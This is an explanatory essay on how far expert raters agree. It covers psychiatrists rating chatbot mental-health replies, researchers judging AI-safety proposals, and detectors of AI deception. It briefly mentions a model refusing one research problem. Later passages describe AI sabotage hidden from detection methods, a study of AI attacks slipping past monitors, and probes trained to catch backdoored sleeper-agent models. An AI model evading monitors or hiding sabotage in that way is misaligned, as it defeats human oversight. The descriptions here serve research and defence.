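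Developers could give raters practice with feedback fairly cheaply by mixing in questions with known answers and telling raters straight away whether they judged correctly. But the wrong answers would have to come from the current version of the model. If raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment had practised on the model before it was trained, they would have learned to look for contradictions and irrelevant quotations, faults that training then removed.

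## Psychiatrists rating answers about mental health

Psychiatrists who rate a chatbot's replies to distressed people should have the expertise that some of Google's contractors lacked. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested how far three psychiatrists agreed when rating such replies.

The researchers wrote prompts in the voice of people with conditions such as depression, psychosis and ADHD. The prompts varied in severity and directness. For example, one person with a drinking problem admits to "drinking a ton more", while another mentions only an after-work routine that has become more "elaborate". GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts, for a total of 360 answers.

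The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going through the rubric and practising on examples. Each then rated every answer alone, without knowing which model had written it. They scored each answer from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, using a rubric that described each level of each factor. Afterwards the researchers interviewed the psychiatrists about how they had decided.

### Two ways to measure agreement

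The intraclass correlation (ICC) asks how much of the variation in ratings comes from the answers themselves:

ICC = V(answers) / (V(answers) + V(raters) + V(rest))

V(answers) is the variance due to differences between answers that all the raters notice. V(raters) is the variance due to some raters being stricter than others on all answers. V(rest) covers everything else, including slips and differences of opinion about a particular answer. An ICC of 1 means perfect agreement, and by a common convention anything below 0.40 is poor.

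The ICC depends on the answers as well as the raters. Suppose differences between the raters contribute a variance of 0.5. If the answers are all fairly similar in quality, with a variance of 0.25, the ICC is 0.33. If some answers are very good and others very bad, with a variance of 2, the same raters get an ICC of 0.8.

Krippendorff's alpha works like the kappa used for proof graders, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, but it can handle any number of raters. Krippendorff advised against drawing conclusions from data with an alpha below 0.67. Alpha is negative when raters disagree more often than randomly paired ratings would. For example, if one rater gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2, they disagree on every answer. Random pairs of their ratings would disagree only about half the time, so alpha is about −1.

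### What the three psychiatrists agreed on

The table gives the ICC for a single rater, alpha, and each psychiatrist's average rating.

| Factor | ICC | Alpha | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
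| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Agreement was poor on every factor. With all factors pooled, the ICC was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in the psychiatrists' ratings reflected agreement about how the answers differed.

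Jafari and colleagues also measured the average distance of an answer's three ratings from their mean. Ratings of 4, 4 and 5 give a deviation of 0.44, and ratings of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67. The psychiatrists disagreed most on topics where a bad answer could do the most damage. The deviation was 0.598 for answers about suicide and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. The paper describes suicide and self-harm as the topics with the most disagreement, although hallucinations are slightly higher in its table, at 0.602.

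These deviations are smaller than one might expect from the ICCs. The psychiatrists rated most answers as fairly harmless, and having so few dangerous answers to agree about would by itself lower the ICC for harm.

Jafari and colleagues explain the negative alpha for boundaries by saying that when one rater scored high, others systematically scored low. This is true of the raters' overall levels, because C gave much lower marks than the others. But the ICC for the same factor is slightly positive, so the psychiatrists did not rank the answers in opposite orders. To remove differences of this kind, *MedHELM* (2025), a set of medical tests for language models, rescales each clinician's scores before measuring agreement.

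Uniform strictness would not harm a reward model trained on comparisons, because a strict rater and a lenient one can still prefer the same answer in any pair. But C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries, so C could rarely have told two answers apart on that factor.

### Three clinical philosophies

In the interviews, each psychiatrist described a different approach. Psychiatrist A put safety first, asked of every answer, "could this hurt someone?", and generally passed answers that avoided active harm, even if they did little good. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold answer a failure if it made the person close the chat. C emphasised cultural context and wanted answers to acknowledge how little information a chatbot has about the person.

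A and C disagreed most clearly about boundaries. C gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 answers that A gave a 4, C gave 163 a 2.

The philosophies fit some of the other ratings less well. Jafari and colleagues take C's high scores on the two harm factors to mean that C saw the most danger, which would match C's low marks elsewhere. But in the rubric, a 5 for severity means "no foreseeable harm". If C followed the rubric, C was the harshest of the three on empathy and boundaries and the most lenient on harm. B saw the most harm, although a different psychiatrist put safety first.

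People also tend to give tidier reasons for their judgments afterwards than they had at the time. Researchers confirmed the neonatal nurses' accounts at a second hospital, but nobody has yet checked whether other psychiatrists with C's outlook would give C's ratings.

### Judging without ever hearing what happened

None of the three psychiatrists could learn from experience which approach was best. The people in the prompts were invented, so no one in distress read the answers. Even with real users, the effects would unfold over months or years. Psychiatrist A gave the example of an answer that reassures someone they are doing fine, which "might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years."

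The raters also lacked information that a clinician would normally have, such as the person's age, history and support at home. B pointed out that the same answer might suit one patient and harm another, and that each rater has to imagine who is receiving it. Two psychiatrists with the same principles could then disagree because they pictured different people.

Research on suicide risk suggests that the predictions underlying these ratings are hard even for clinicians who have met the patient. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) reviews several large analyses. In one, clinicians had rated about 70% of the patients who later harmed themselves as not at risk, and about 80% of those they considered high-risk did not harm themselves. Their predictions were only slightly better than chance.

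*Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* cites a study that measures clinicians' accuracy as the chance that they rate someone who later attempts suicide as higher-risk than someone who doesn't, so random guessing would score 0.5. Clinicians scored 0.73 for suicide attempts but only 0.55 for deaths, and the score for deaths was not distinguishable from chance.

Suicide is hard to predict in large part because it is rare. Teismann and colleagues consider a method that flags 56% of the people who will die by suicide and clears 79% of those who won't. Among patients recently discharged from psychiatric hospital, it would raise about 77 false alarms for every correct warning when predicting suicide over the next year, and about 660 when predicting it over the next week. Many people also hide suicidal thoughts, and the thoughts can change quickly.

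*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a review of the research, found that the algorithms predicted these outcomes no better than traditional risk scales. So the clinicians probably weren't overlooking some strong cue in the records.

Feedback is misleading too. If a clinician admits a patient to hospital and the patient survives, the clinician can't tell whether the admission saved the patient's life or was unnecessary.

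Parts of rating an answer are much easier than predicting a suicide. A psychiatrist can object to a chatbot describing a suicide method without predicting what the reader will do. But most of the 360 answers were not so clearly harmful, and choosing between two decent ones requires guessing what a stranger will do after reading them.

### Error to average out, or values that averaging erases

Developers usually treat disagreement as error. On this view, each rating is the answer's true quality plus a mistake, and the mistakes cancel if enough people rate. A standard formula gives the ICC for the average of k raters:

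ICC of average = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

The pooled intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single psychiatrist's ratings is 0.269. Averaging the ratings of three psychiatrists would raise it to 0.525, and averaging nine would raise it above 0.75, which counts as excellent. Ratings of boundaries would need 32 psychiatrists to reach that level, which is expensive but possible.

However, the formula shows only that another panel of 32 psychiatrists would produce similar averages. This would be true whether the psychiatrists were making random slips or were firmly divided over principles, so even a very stable average could describe a view that no psychiatrist holds.

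This happened with boundaries. When A gave a 4 and C gave a 2, their average was 3, which in the rubric means that the answer has a partial disclaimer and is mildly over-directive. Neither rater thought the disclaimer was partial. A thought the chatbot's role was clear enough, and C thought the answer had no proper disclaimer.

An average can also pick a winner that nobody would have picked. Suppose two psychiatrists rate three replies to someone who mentions suicidal thoughts:

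| Reply | First psychiatrist | Second psychiatrist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urges the person to call emergency services now | 5 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Listens and keeps the person talking | 1 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Mentions a helpline, then carries on chatting | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |

The third reply has the highest average rating, so a reward model trained on the averages would favour it. It may be a sensible compromise, since both psychiatrists put it second. But it could also be too casual for someone in immediate danger and drive away someone who was only starting to open up. Jafari and colleagues call averaging a policy choice because it determines which mistakes the system makes and who bears them.

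They conclude that the psychiatrists disagree on principle and that further calibration would not resolve the disagreement. Their evidence is good on boundaries, where C applied one standard to nearly everything and could state it, but weaker on the other factors. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed with themselves. Severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.914, which suggests that the psychiatrists formed one overall impression of risk and used it for both ratings.

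Some of the disagreement may also be about facts. Constant reminders that a chatbot is "only an AI" may keep people from relying on it too much, or may drive isolated people away. A trial could measure both effects. That would narrow the disagreement, though psychiatrists might still weigh the effects differently.

### How much three raters can establish

Only one psychiatrist in the study holds each philosophy, so we can't separate the effect of C's interest in culture from that of C's training, temperament or reading of the rubric. All three psychiatrists trained in the United States. The pooled ICC has a narrow confidence interval, from 0.245 to 0.293, but that can hardly reflect the uncertainty about which psychiatrists took part. Jafari and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof, which shows that qualified people can disagree this much but not that they usually do. They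 say that others need to repeat it with more experts.

Agreement is also low outside psychiatry. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), four physicians rated AI summaries of health data. Even for the average of all four, the ICC was 0.416 on harm and −0.088 on whether the reasoning was justifiable. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases in HealthBench, OpenAI's large test of medical conversations, even though they were giving yes-or-no verdicts on specific criteria.

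The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025) reports that OpenAI's experts agreed 71–77% of the time. This is hard to compare with the ICC of 0.269 because raw agreement includes agreement by chance. Two raters who each passed 90% of answers at random would agree 82% of the time. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) gives the same reason why a chance-corrected score can be low despite high raw agreement.

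*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer comparison, and its clinicians agreed with each other far more. Six mental health clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, many of whom showed signs of suicide risk. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, and alpha was 0.77.

The clinicians used a form with 30 specific items. They recorded, for example, whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts or named a crisis service open around the clock, instead of giving a general mark for safety. The most serious failing in each aspect determined the rating for that aspect. The clinicians received training beforehand and general feedback after every 30 conversations.

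So clinicians can agree about answers on suicide, but the form may not be the only reason they did. About a quarter of the ratings were "high potential for harm" and nearly a third were "best practice", so the answers differed more than in Jafari and colleagues' study, which may have made agreement easier. All six clinicians also worked for Spring Health, the company that develops the test, and may have shared its approach to care. They still disagreed on a quarter of the ratings. The most common disagreement was between the best rating and the worst, perhaps because overlooking one serious failing can change a rating from worst to best.

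Raters using a detailed form agree partly because its designers have already settled some questions of value. If the form requires answers to mention a crisis service, a clinician who thinks that a helpline number can feel like a brush-off has nowhere to record that view. Agreement among the raters therefore doesn't show that the designers were right to include the requirement.

Still, it seems better to make the decision there than to leave it to an average of the ratings. A and C would almost certainly have agreed on whether an answer contained the words "I am an AI", but they disagreed about how much that mattered. If raters record whether the words appear and developers openly decide how much they matter, a hospital or a crisis line can see the weighting and change it.

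### Ratings with no settled view behind them

Both readings assume that a rater has a view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings don't reflect one. They draw on public opinion research since 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people answered the same political question almost at random when asked again months later, because they had no opinion but gave an answer anyway.

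Ghafouri and colleagues found similar behaviour in PRISM, the dataset with the question about the South African president. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 the first time and 54 the second. The second person may have had real but competing reactions, and found the reply balanced on one day and evasive on another.

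Wording also affected ratings in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

For their most quoted result, the researchers simulated what happens when developers leave out the less consistent annotators. They took majority votes from simulated panels of five on whether each request was harmful, and the filtering flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators also rated requests as more harmful, by about 13 points out of 100.

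That is a large effect for such an ordinary-looking choice, but it doesn't mean the original labels were wrong. In this analysis, "inconsistent" annotators were those whose ratings varied a lot among requests on one theme, such as self-harm, compared with their ratings in general, not those who had contradicted themselves about the same request. Someone who carefully distinguishes a worried question about self-harm from a request for methods would look less consistent than someone who rates everything on the subject at 95. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

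Repeating questions is still a good idea and would have helped with the psychiatrists. If C had rated 30 of the answers again a month later and given the same marks, C would seem to be applying a settled standard. If the marks had moved by a point or two, some of the disagreement would be ordinary error. As Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, repetition can't reveal everything. A rater who reads "helpful" as "comforting" may do so every time, so developers would also have to ask raters what they took the word to mean.

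### Whether strain changes what raters prefer

Working conditions might also affect a rater's judgment. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters who spend long periods on distressing material may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. They have a plan to test this hypothesis but no data yet.

They illustrate the possible effect with invented numbers. If raters make 20% of their comparisons under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply, the overall preference for that reply rises by 3 points. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove the shift, just as averaging does not remove other shared biases from a reward model. Training could then amplify the shift.

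The idea is plausible but not yet well supported. Most of the public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators, who review violent and abusive material, and much less is known about people who compare chatbot replies. Strain might also have the opposite effect, leading raters to prefer short, detached answers that let them move on. The proposed pilot study would check whether software can reliably measure comforting language in the output of public models. If it found a clear difference between models, that still wouldn't show that tired or distressed raters had caused it.

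A company with its own raters could test the central claim much more directly. It could show one group of raters a pair of replies early in a shift and again after several hours of distressing prompts. A second group would also see the pair twice, but with neutral prompts in between. If strain has the proposed effect, the first group should move towards the comforting reply more than the second.

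## Researchers and models judging AI safety proposals

Someone who rates a proposal for AI safety research is in a similar position to the psychiatrists. Most proposals never become projects, and the value of those that do may depend on AI systems that nobody has built yet. The ratings still matter because AI developers want models to take over some of this research, and a model that can't tell a promising idea from a poor one would waste a lot of time and computing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how much experienced researchers agree about such proposals and whether models can predict their preferences.

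### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. The team gave it 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship, and had it work out questions that might have prompted them. It then wrote 80 new proposals for each question, and several rounds of mostly automatic selection cut each set of 80 to three. That left 135 proposals on 45 questions. One of them would test whether an AI can more easily get an attack past its monitors after seeing side effects of the monitoring, such as delays.

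Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals. Each proposal had four raters, who scored it from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (comparable to a full-time safety researcher's) and stated whether their confidence was weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The two pairs never discussed the proposal with each other.

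Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair. This is a better test than comparing discussion partners, who can lead each other into the same mistake. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of someone in the other pair 53% of the time, barely more often than by chance.

The proposals may have been too similar for the raters to agree much more than they did. About 72% of scores were a 2 or a 3, so there were few extreme cases to agree about, as with the psychiatrists' ratings of harm.

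### What discussion added

The table shows how often the two pairs agreed, according to the confidence of the researcher whose preference Baig and colleagues were testing.

| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Agreement rose only for strong-confidence preferences, which made up less than a fifth of the total. That rise was nine points on about 70 comparisons, or roughly one standard error, so it could easily be chance. Averaging two partners' scores from before they talked gave 57% agreement, which suggests the conversation itself added something, but this result is based on only 44 comparisons.

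Recordings of the conversations help show which disagreements discussion can resolve. A model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. A partner can clear up most of these quickly. But 23% came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and another 21% from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. In one case, a researcher liked a proposal as a simple first step, while the partner thought it lacked novelty, and both kept their rankings even though they understood each other.

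It still seems sensible to have people rate proposals alone before discussing them. The first ratings record each person's own view, and the discussion catches misreadings that would otherwise look like differences of taste.

### How filtering produced 77%

To build a benchmark for models, Baig and colleagues kept a researcher's preference only if the researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. Among strong-confidence preferences, requiring the two-point gap raised agreement from 68% to 83% for proposals answering the same question, and from 64% to 79% for those answering different questions. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

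Often no other researcher had rated both proposals in a pair. Baig and colleagues therefore took a score for each proposal from the other discussion pair, though the two scores could come from different people, and checked which proposal scored higher. This matched the benchmark's label 77% of the time. In their summary, they report 83% agreement on the 50 pairs of proposals where another researcher had rated both.

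The 77% is therefore an estimate of agreement on unusually clear cases, and researchers would agree less about typical proposals. It may also be slightly too high, because the argument for using the filters is that they raised agreement in the same data. Without the four most frequent proposals, agreement falls to about 70%. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels and another supplied 27, so a model could score well by learning those two researchers' preferences.

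### Models close to guessing

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. Accuracy ranged from 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Claude Fable 5, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, though both were among the strongest models at other work. Each figure has a margin of error of about ten points. If 19 models had guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would have scored about 60% on average, so Fable 5's score by itself is weak evidence that it can beat guessing.

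Fable 5's improvement with extra reasoning is somewhat better evidence. It rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time. But it was the only model that improved in both settings, and both settings used the same 92 pairs.

Swapping the order of the proposals changed the stated probabilities by an average of 25 percentage points for the least steady model and about four for Fable 5. Some of this was ordinary inconsistency, since the models also changed their answers when they saw the same order twice. Even after Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, the models that were more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate.

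Models also confused the quality of a proposal with how well it answered the question it was written for. They were instructed to ignore how well the proposal fit the question, but 42% of their explanations were based on it when both proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five models by 17 points on average, though this was tested on only 18 pairs. This looks like the attribute substitution Kahneman described in people, because checking a proposal against a question is much easier than judging whether the research is worth doing.

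Even without that mistake, the models and the researchers seem to value different things. A model usually preferred the proposal it rated as more important, but these ratings were barely related to the researchers' choices. The researchers tended to prefer proposals that models rated as more novel. These data can't show whose taste is better, because nobody carried out the proposals. The score measures only agreement with the researchers, so even a model that scored 100% could choose proposals that lead to poor research.

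### Ten minutes per proposal

One could reasonably object that neither side had enough time. The researchers spent 90 minutes working alone on 15 proposals and then an hour discussing them, or about ten minutes per proposal. The models judged from the text alone, without discussion. A model that could search the literature or argue with another model might do better.

Baig and colleagues report a side experiment that supports the objection. Researchers compared proposals from the team's elaborate Opus 4.6 system with human-written ones, and with proposals from plain Opus 4.6, this time without discussing them or stating their confidence. The system's proposals won about half of the comparisons in each set. The proposals may have been equally good, but the researchers also agreed with each other only about half the time, so they may have been guessing. Baig and colleagues concluded that the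 researchers had needed more time and a discussion.

In December 2025, they also ran a test in a real selection meeting, entering two proposals written by a different AI system among the candidates for the Fellows Program without telling the selectors. One came last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that an AI had written them. More time would probably help raters understand such proposals, but it wouldn't show them which ones lead to useful results.

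### What 100 hours of work revealed

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested research ideas by having 43 researchers carry them out. Each researcher chose a topic and was randomly assigned an idea on it, written by either an expert or an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of the ideas were new ways of prompting language models. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote short papers about them.

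Reviewers had already scored the ideas from 1 to 10. A second group of 58 reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing who had written the ideas.

| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
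| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI's ideas went from leading on every measure before the projects to trailing on every measure afterwards. With only 43 projects, their final deficit could be due to chance, but their much larger drop in scores is statistically significant.

Reviewers of the original ideas often assumed that the method would work, so in effect they rated how good each project would be if it did. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper if its experiments succeeded, but admitted that the method might prove useless. Once there were results, nearly every reviewer considered them, and many also noticed weak comparisons, missing analyses and high computing costs that the first reviewers had overlooked.

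The AI also proposed impressive studies that were impractical within the time and budget. One reviewer was excited by a plan to have native speakers of several languages assess a model's answers. The researcher carrying it out had to use a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised that choice. Six of the AI's ideas lost a human evaluation in this way, and none of the experts' ideas did. But Si and colleagues got the same overall result when they left those six out.

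The first reviewers were not much better at predicting which individual ideas would turn out well. Scores from before and after somebody carried out the ideas were mostly only weakly correlated, and the AI ideas that had seemed more exciting tended to seem less exciting afterward.

The later scores are still reviewers' judgments. A reviewer who spends 50 minutes with a paper and its code knows far more than one who reads a plan, but may still admire a method that nobody ever uses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model, so the study is better evidence about reviewers than about the ideas today's models produce. The researchers in Baig and colleagues' study were in the same position as the first group of reviewers, but had even less information.

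### Predicting which method will score higher

Some questions about research have answers that don't depend on a reviewer's opinion. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 experts on language models and similar systems to read descriptions of two methods from a published paper and judge which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Each of the 45 pairs went to five experts, who took about nine minutes per pair.

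The majority verdict was right for 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%. The experts had little shared insight into these pairs. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, but five people tossing coins would do so about 69% of the time, because each person's vote helps to decide the majority.

The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it consult older papers. It was right on 29 of the same 45 pairs, seven more than the experts. That lead is small, but the system was also right on 77% of a full set of 1,585 pairs, which is far above chance. Without the training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%.

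Training the model to write out its reasoning first left it at about 48%, probably because it learned from its own reasoning, which was mostly unsound. In this case, training it on outcomes to give a fast verdict worked much better.

These experts performed poorly even though, unlike the psychiatrists, they work in a field where experiments give clear results, perhaps because each has seen the results of only a few dozen projects up close. They also learn mostly from published papers, which seldom cover failed methods, so they see a filtered set of cases, as the personnel manager did. The trained model had feedback on more comparisons than most people could study in a career.

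Newer models do better without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs on eight tasks, then ran the changed programs. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes, and its predictions accounted for about half the variation in results (R² = 0.49). Under a simple statistical model, picking the idea Claude rated highest from many would give about 70% (√0.49) of the gain from picking the best one.

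The 82% may overstate the model's ability, because the researchers had asked for half of the changes to make the score worse, and some of those may have been easy to spot. Every model also underestimated how large the effects would be. For a change that improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2. Its accuracy varied a lot by task, with an R² of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments but only 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

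Records of past results can make up for a model's smaller size. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) reports that a model with 2 billion parameters, trained on fewer than a thousand logged training runs, matched Claude Opus 5 at predicting how later runs would go. Giving a leading model a database of 1,726 past runs to consult cut its errors by 39%.

Models and experts both do much worse in fields further from computing. *SciPredict* (2026) tested predictions of experiments in the natural sciences. Models were right 14% to 26% of the time and human experts about 20%. But the experts were well calibrated, so they had some idea of which predictions to trust.

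### Choosing experiments when results come quickly

A researcher can also be good at learning from results without being able to predict them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this with eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. A model or human expert proposed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it and reported the score, and the model or expert used the result to plan the next experiment. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor.

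Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best expert attempt on each as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Roughly speaking, it needed 17 hours to match what the best expert attempt achieved in 40. The model's average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The model refused one of the eight problems, but excluding that problem for everyone hardly changed the result.

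These were good conditions for learning, because scoring usually took less than ten minutes and contained little random error. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scores and the scoring method, and the efficiency of an older model, Claude Opus 5, fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be chance. The experts might also have lost just as much efficiency without scores, since they had never worked that way. Still, a drop is what one would expect if the model relied on quick feedback.

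The experts were still better at judging whether a result was real. The best of them began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for components that were new to the research literature. They found none in 540 submissions from the models and none in the experts' submissions. The test therefore measures how well people and models combine and adjust known methods. It doesn't cover choosing which problem to work on, a large part of what Baig and colleagues' researchers were judging.

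### Training a judge on scientists' taste

When no quick score exists, developers can train a judge on opinions instead. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists who had posted preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate hypotheses that models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. They received 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists, far more than Baig and colleagues could collect from ten people.

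Ordinary language models were poor judges of these hypotheses. Their ratings mostly fell in a narrow, fairly favourable range, and they strongly preferred AI-written hypotheses when judging novelty. A reward model with 14 billion parameters, trained on the scientists' preferences, did up to 27% better than leading judge models. It also agreed with reviewers more than the reviewers agreed with each other. Goldberg's models of psychologists make this result less surprising.

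Relying on the scientists' knowledge would also mean relying on their biases. They favoured probable, familiar hypotheses over novel ones, and senior scientists were less willing to pursue any AI-written hypothesis, however highly they rated it. That caution may be wise, or it may lead them to reject the occasional idea that would change a field. They also rated how likely each hypothesis was to be true, but finding out how often they were right would require running the experiments.

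### Proposals about systems that don't exist yet

The work on predicting experiments suggests a way to at least partly improve judgments of safety proposals. The proposal about monitors would end with a measurement of how much more often attacks succeed when the AI has seen the side effects. Raters could write down their predictions of this measurement before the project started. After fifty such projects, a fellowship would know whose predictions to trust and could train a model on the results. It would also have to run a few randomly chosen proposals that raters disliked, to learn which good ideas they tend to reject.

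Researchers could then resolve some of the disagreements that Baig and colleagues recorded. If two researchers disagree about whether a technique will generalise to another current model, an experiment can settle it within weeks. They can sometimes resolve disagreements about the behaviour of future AI when the next generation of models arrives, which may be only months away.

A safety proposal often depends on the claim that its results will still hold when AI systems are much more capable. Feedback from today's experiments could mislead researchers about this. Suppose a method for catching hidden sabotage works on every current model because none of them is good at hiding it. Each success would be real and would make researchers more confident, but they would have learned very little about a model that knew how the method worked and could avoid it.

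## Detectors of deception in AI systems

A method for catching sabotage by an AI has to work even when the AI is trying to hide it. People have been trying to catch each other's lies for much longer, and they are still bad at it. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of deception judgments*, combined results from 24,483 judges who had tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without special training or equipment. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

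In experiments, judges recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, so they leaned towards believing people. This tendency works better outside the laboratory, where lies are less common. Experiments usually make half of the statements lies, a convention that *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines. If only one statement in ten were a lie, the judges would be right about 60% of the time. Someone who believed every statement would be right 90% of the time but would catch no lies.

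Professionals don't seem to detect lies better than other people. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes a later analysis of individual judges by Bond and DePaulo. Experienced judges had no advantage over inexperienced ones, and the best scored about 75%, no higher than the top score expected if everyone had guessed.

Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, used the lens model to ask whether people detect lies poorly because they rely on the wrong cues or because good cues hardly exist. They found that people tend to suspect speakers who seem incompetent, which is more reasonable than it sounds because the cues people use mostly match the cues that go with lying (good "matching" in the lens equation). The main problem is that liars behave too much like honest people for the cues to predict lying well (low "predictability").

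Everyday life also makes the few weak cues hard to learn. People who fall for a good lie usually never find out, and the lies that do come to light tend to be the clumsy ones. People who wrongly suspect someone honest also learn little, because an honest denial sounds just like a liar's. A detective may get a confession weeks later, when it is hard to remember how the suspect behaved in the first interview. In this wicked learning environment, a detective can become more confident over thirty years without becoming more accurate.

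### How a detector learns

A deception detector can use a model's text or its internal activity. In a text-based detector, a second model reads the conversation, sometimes including the reasoning the first model wrote before answering, and judges whether the answer was a lie. Developers can prompt the second model to do this or train it on labelled examples.

A detector of internal activity is usually a probe. While a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation (a) by a weight (w), adds a constant (b), and turns the total into a probability:

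P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b))

Training adjusts the probe's weights so that it assigns high probabilities to deceptive examples and low ones to honest examples. The developer then chooses a threshold above which the probe flags an answer as deceptive. A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest answers.

Deception detectors can be trained on very simple examples. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes probes trained on pairs such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with "yes" and once with "no". The probes worked well on models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. Anthropic left open whether they would work on a model that had become deceptive without anyone intending it.

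Whatever input a detector uses, someone has to label examples as deceptive or honest to train and test it. The detector learns any difference between the two groups that helps separate them. If all the deceptive examples come from role-play and all the honest ones from ordinary questions, it may learn to detect role-play.

### What a label has to establish

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, where an AI tries to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal. That label is a claim about what the model believes and what it is trying to do. A false answer alone doesn't establish either, since the model may just be mistaken.

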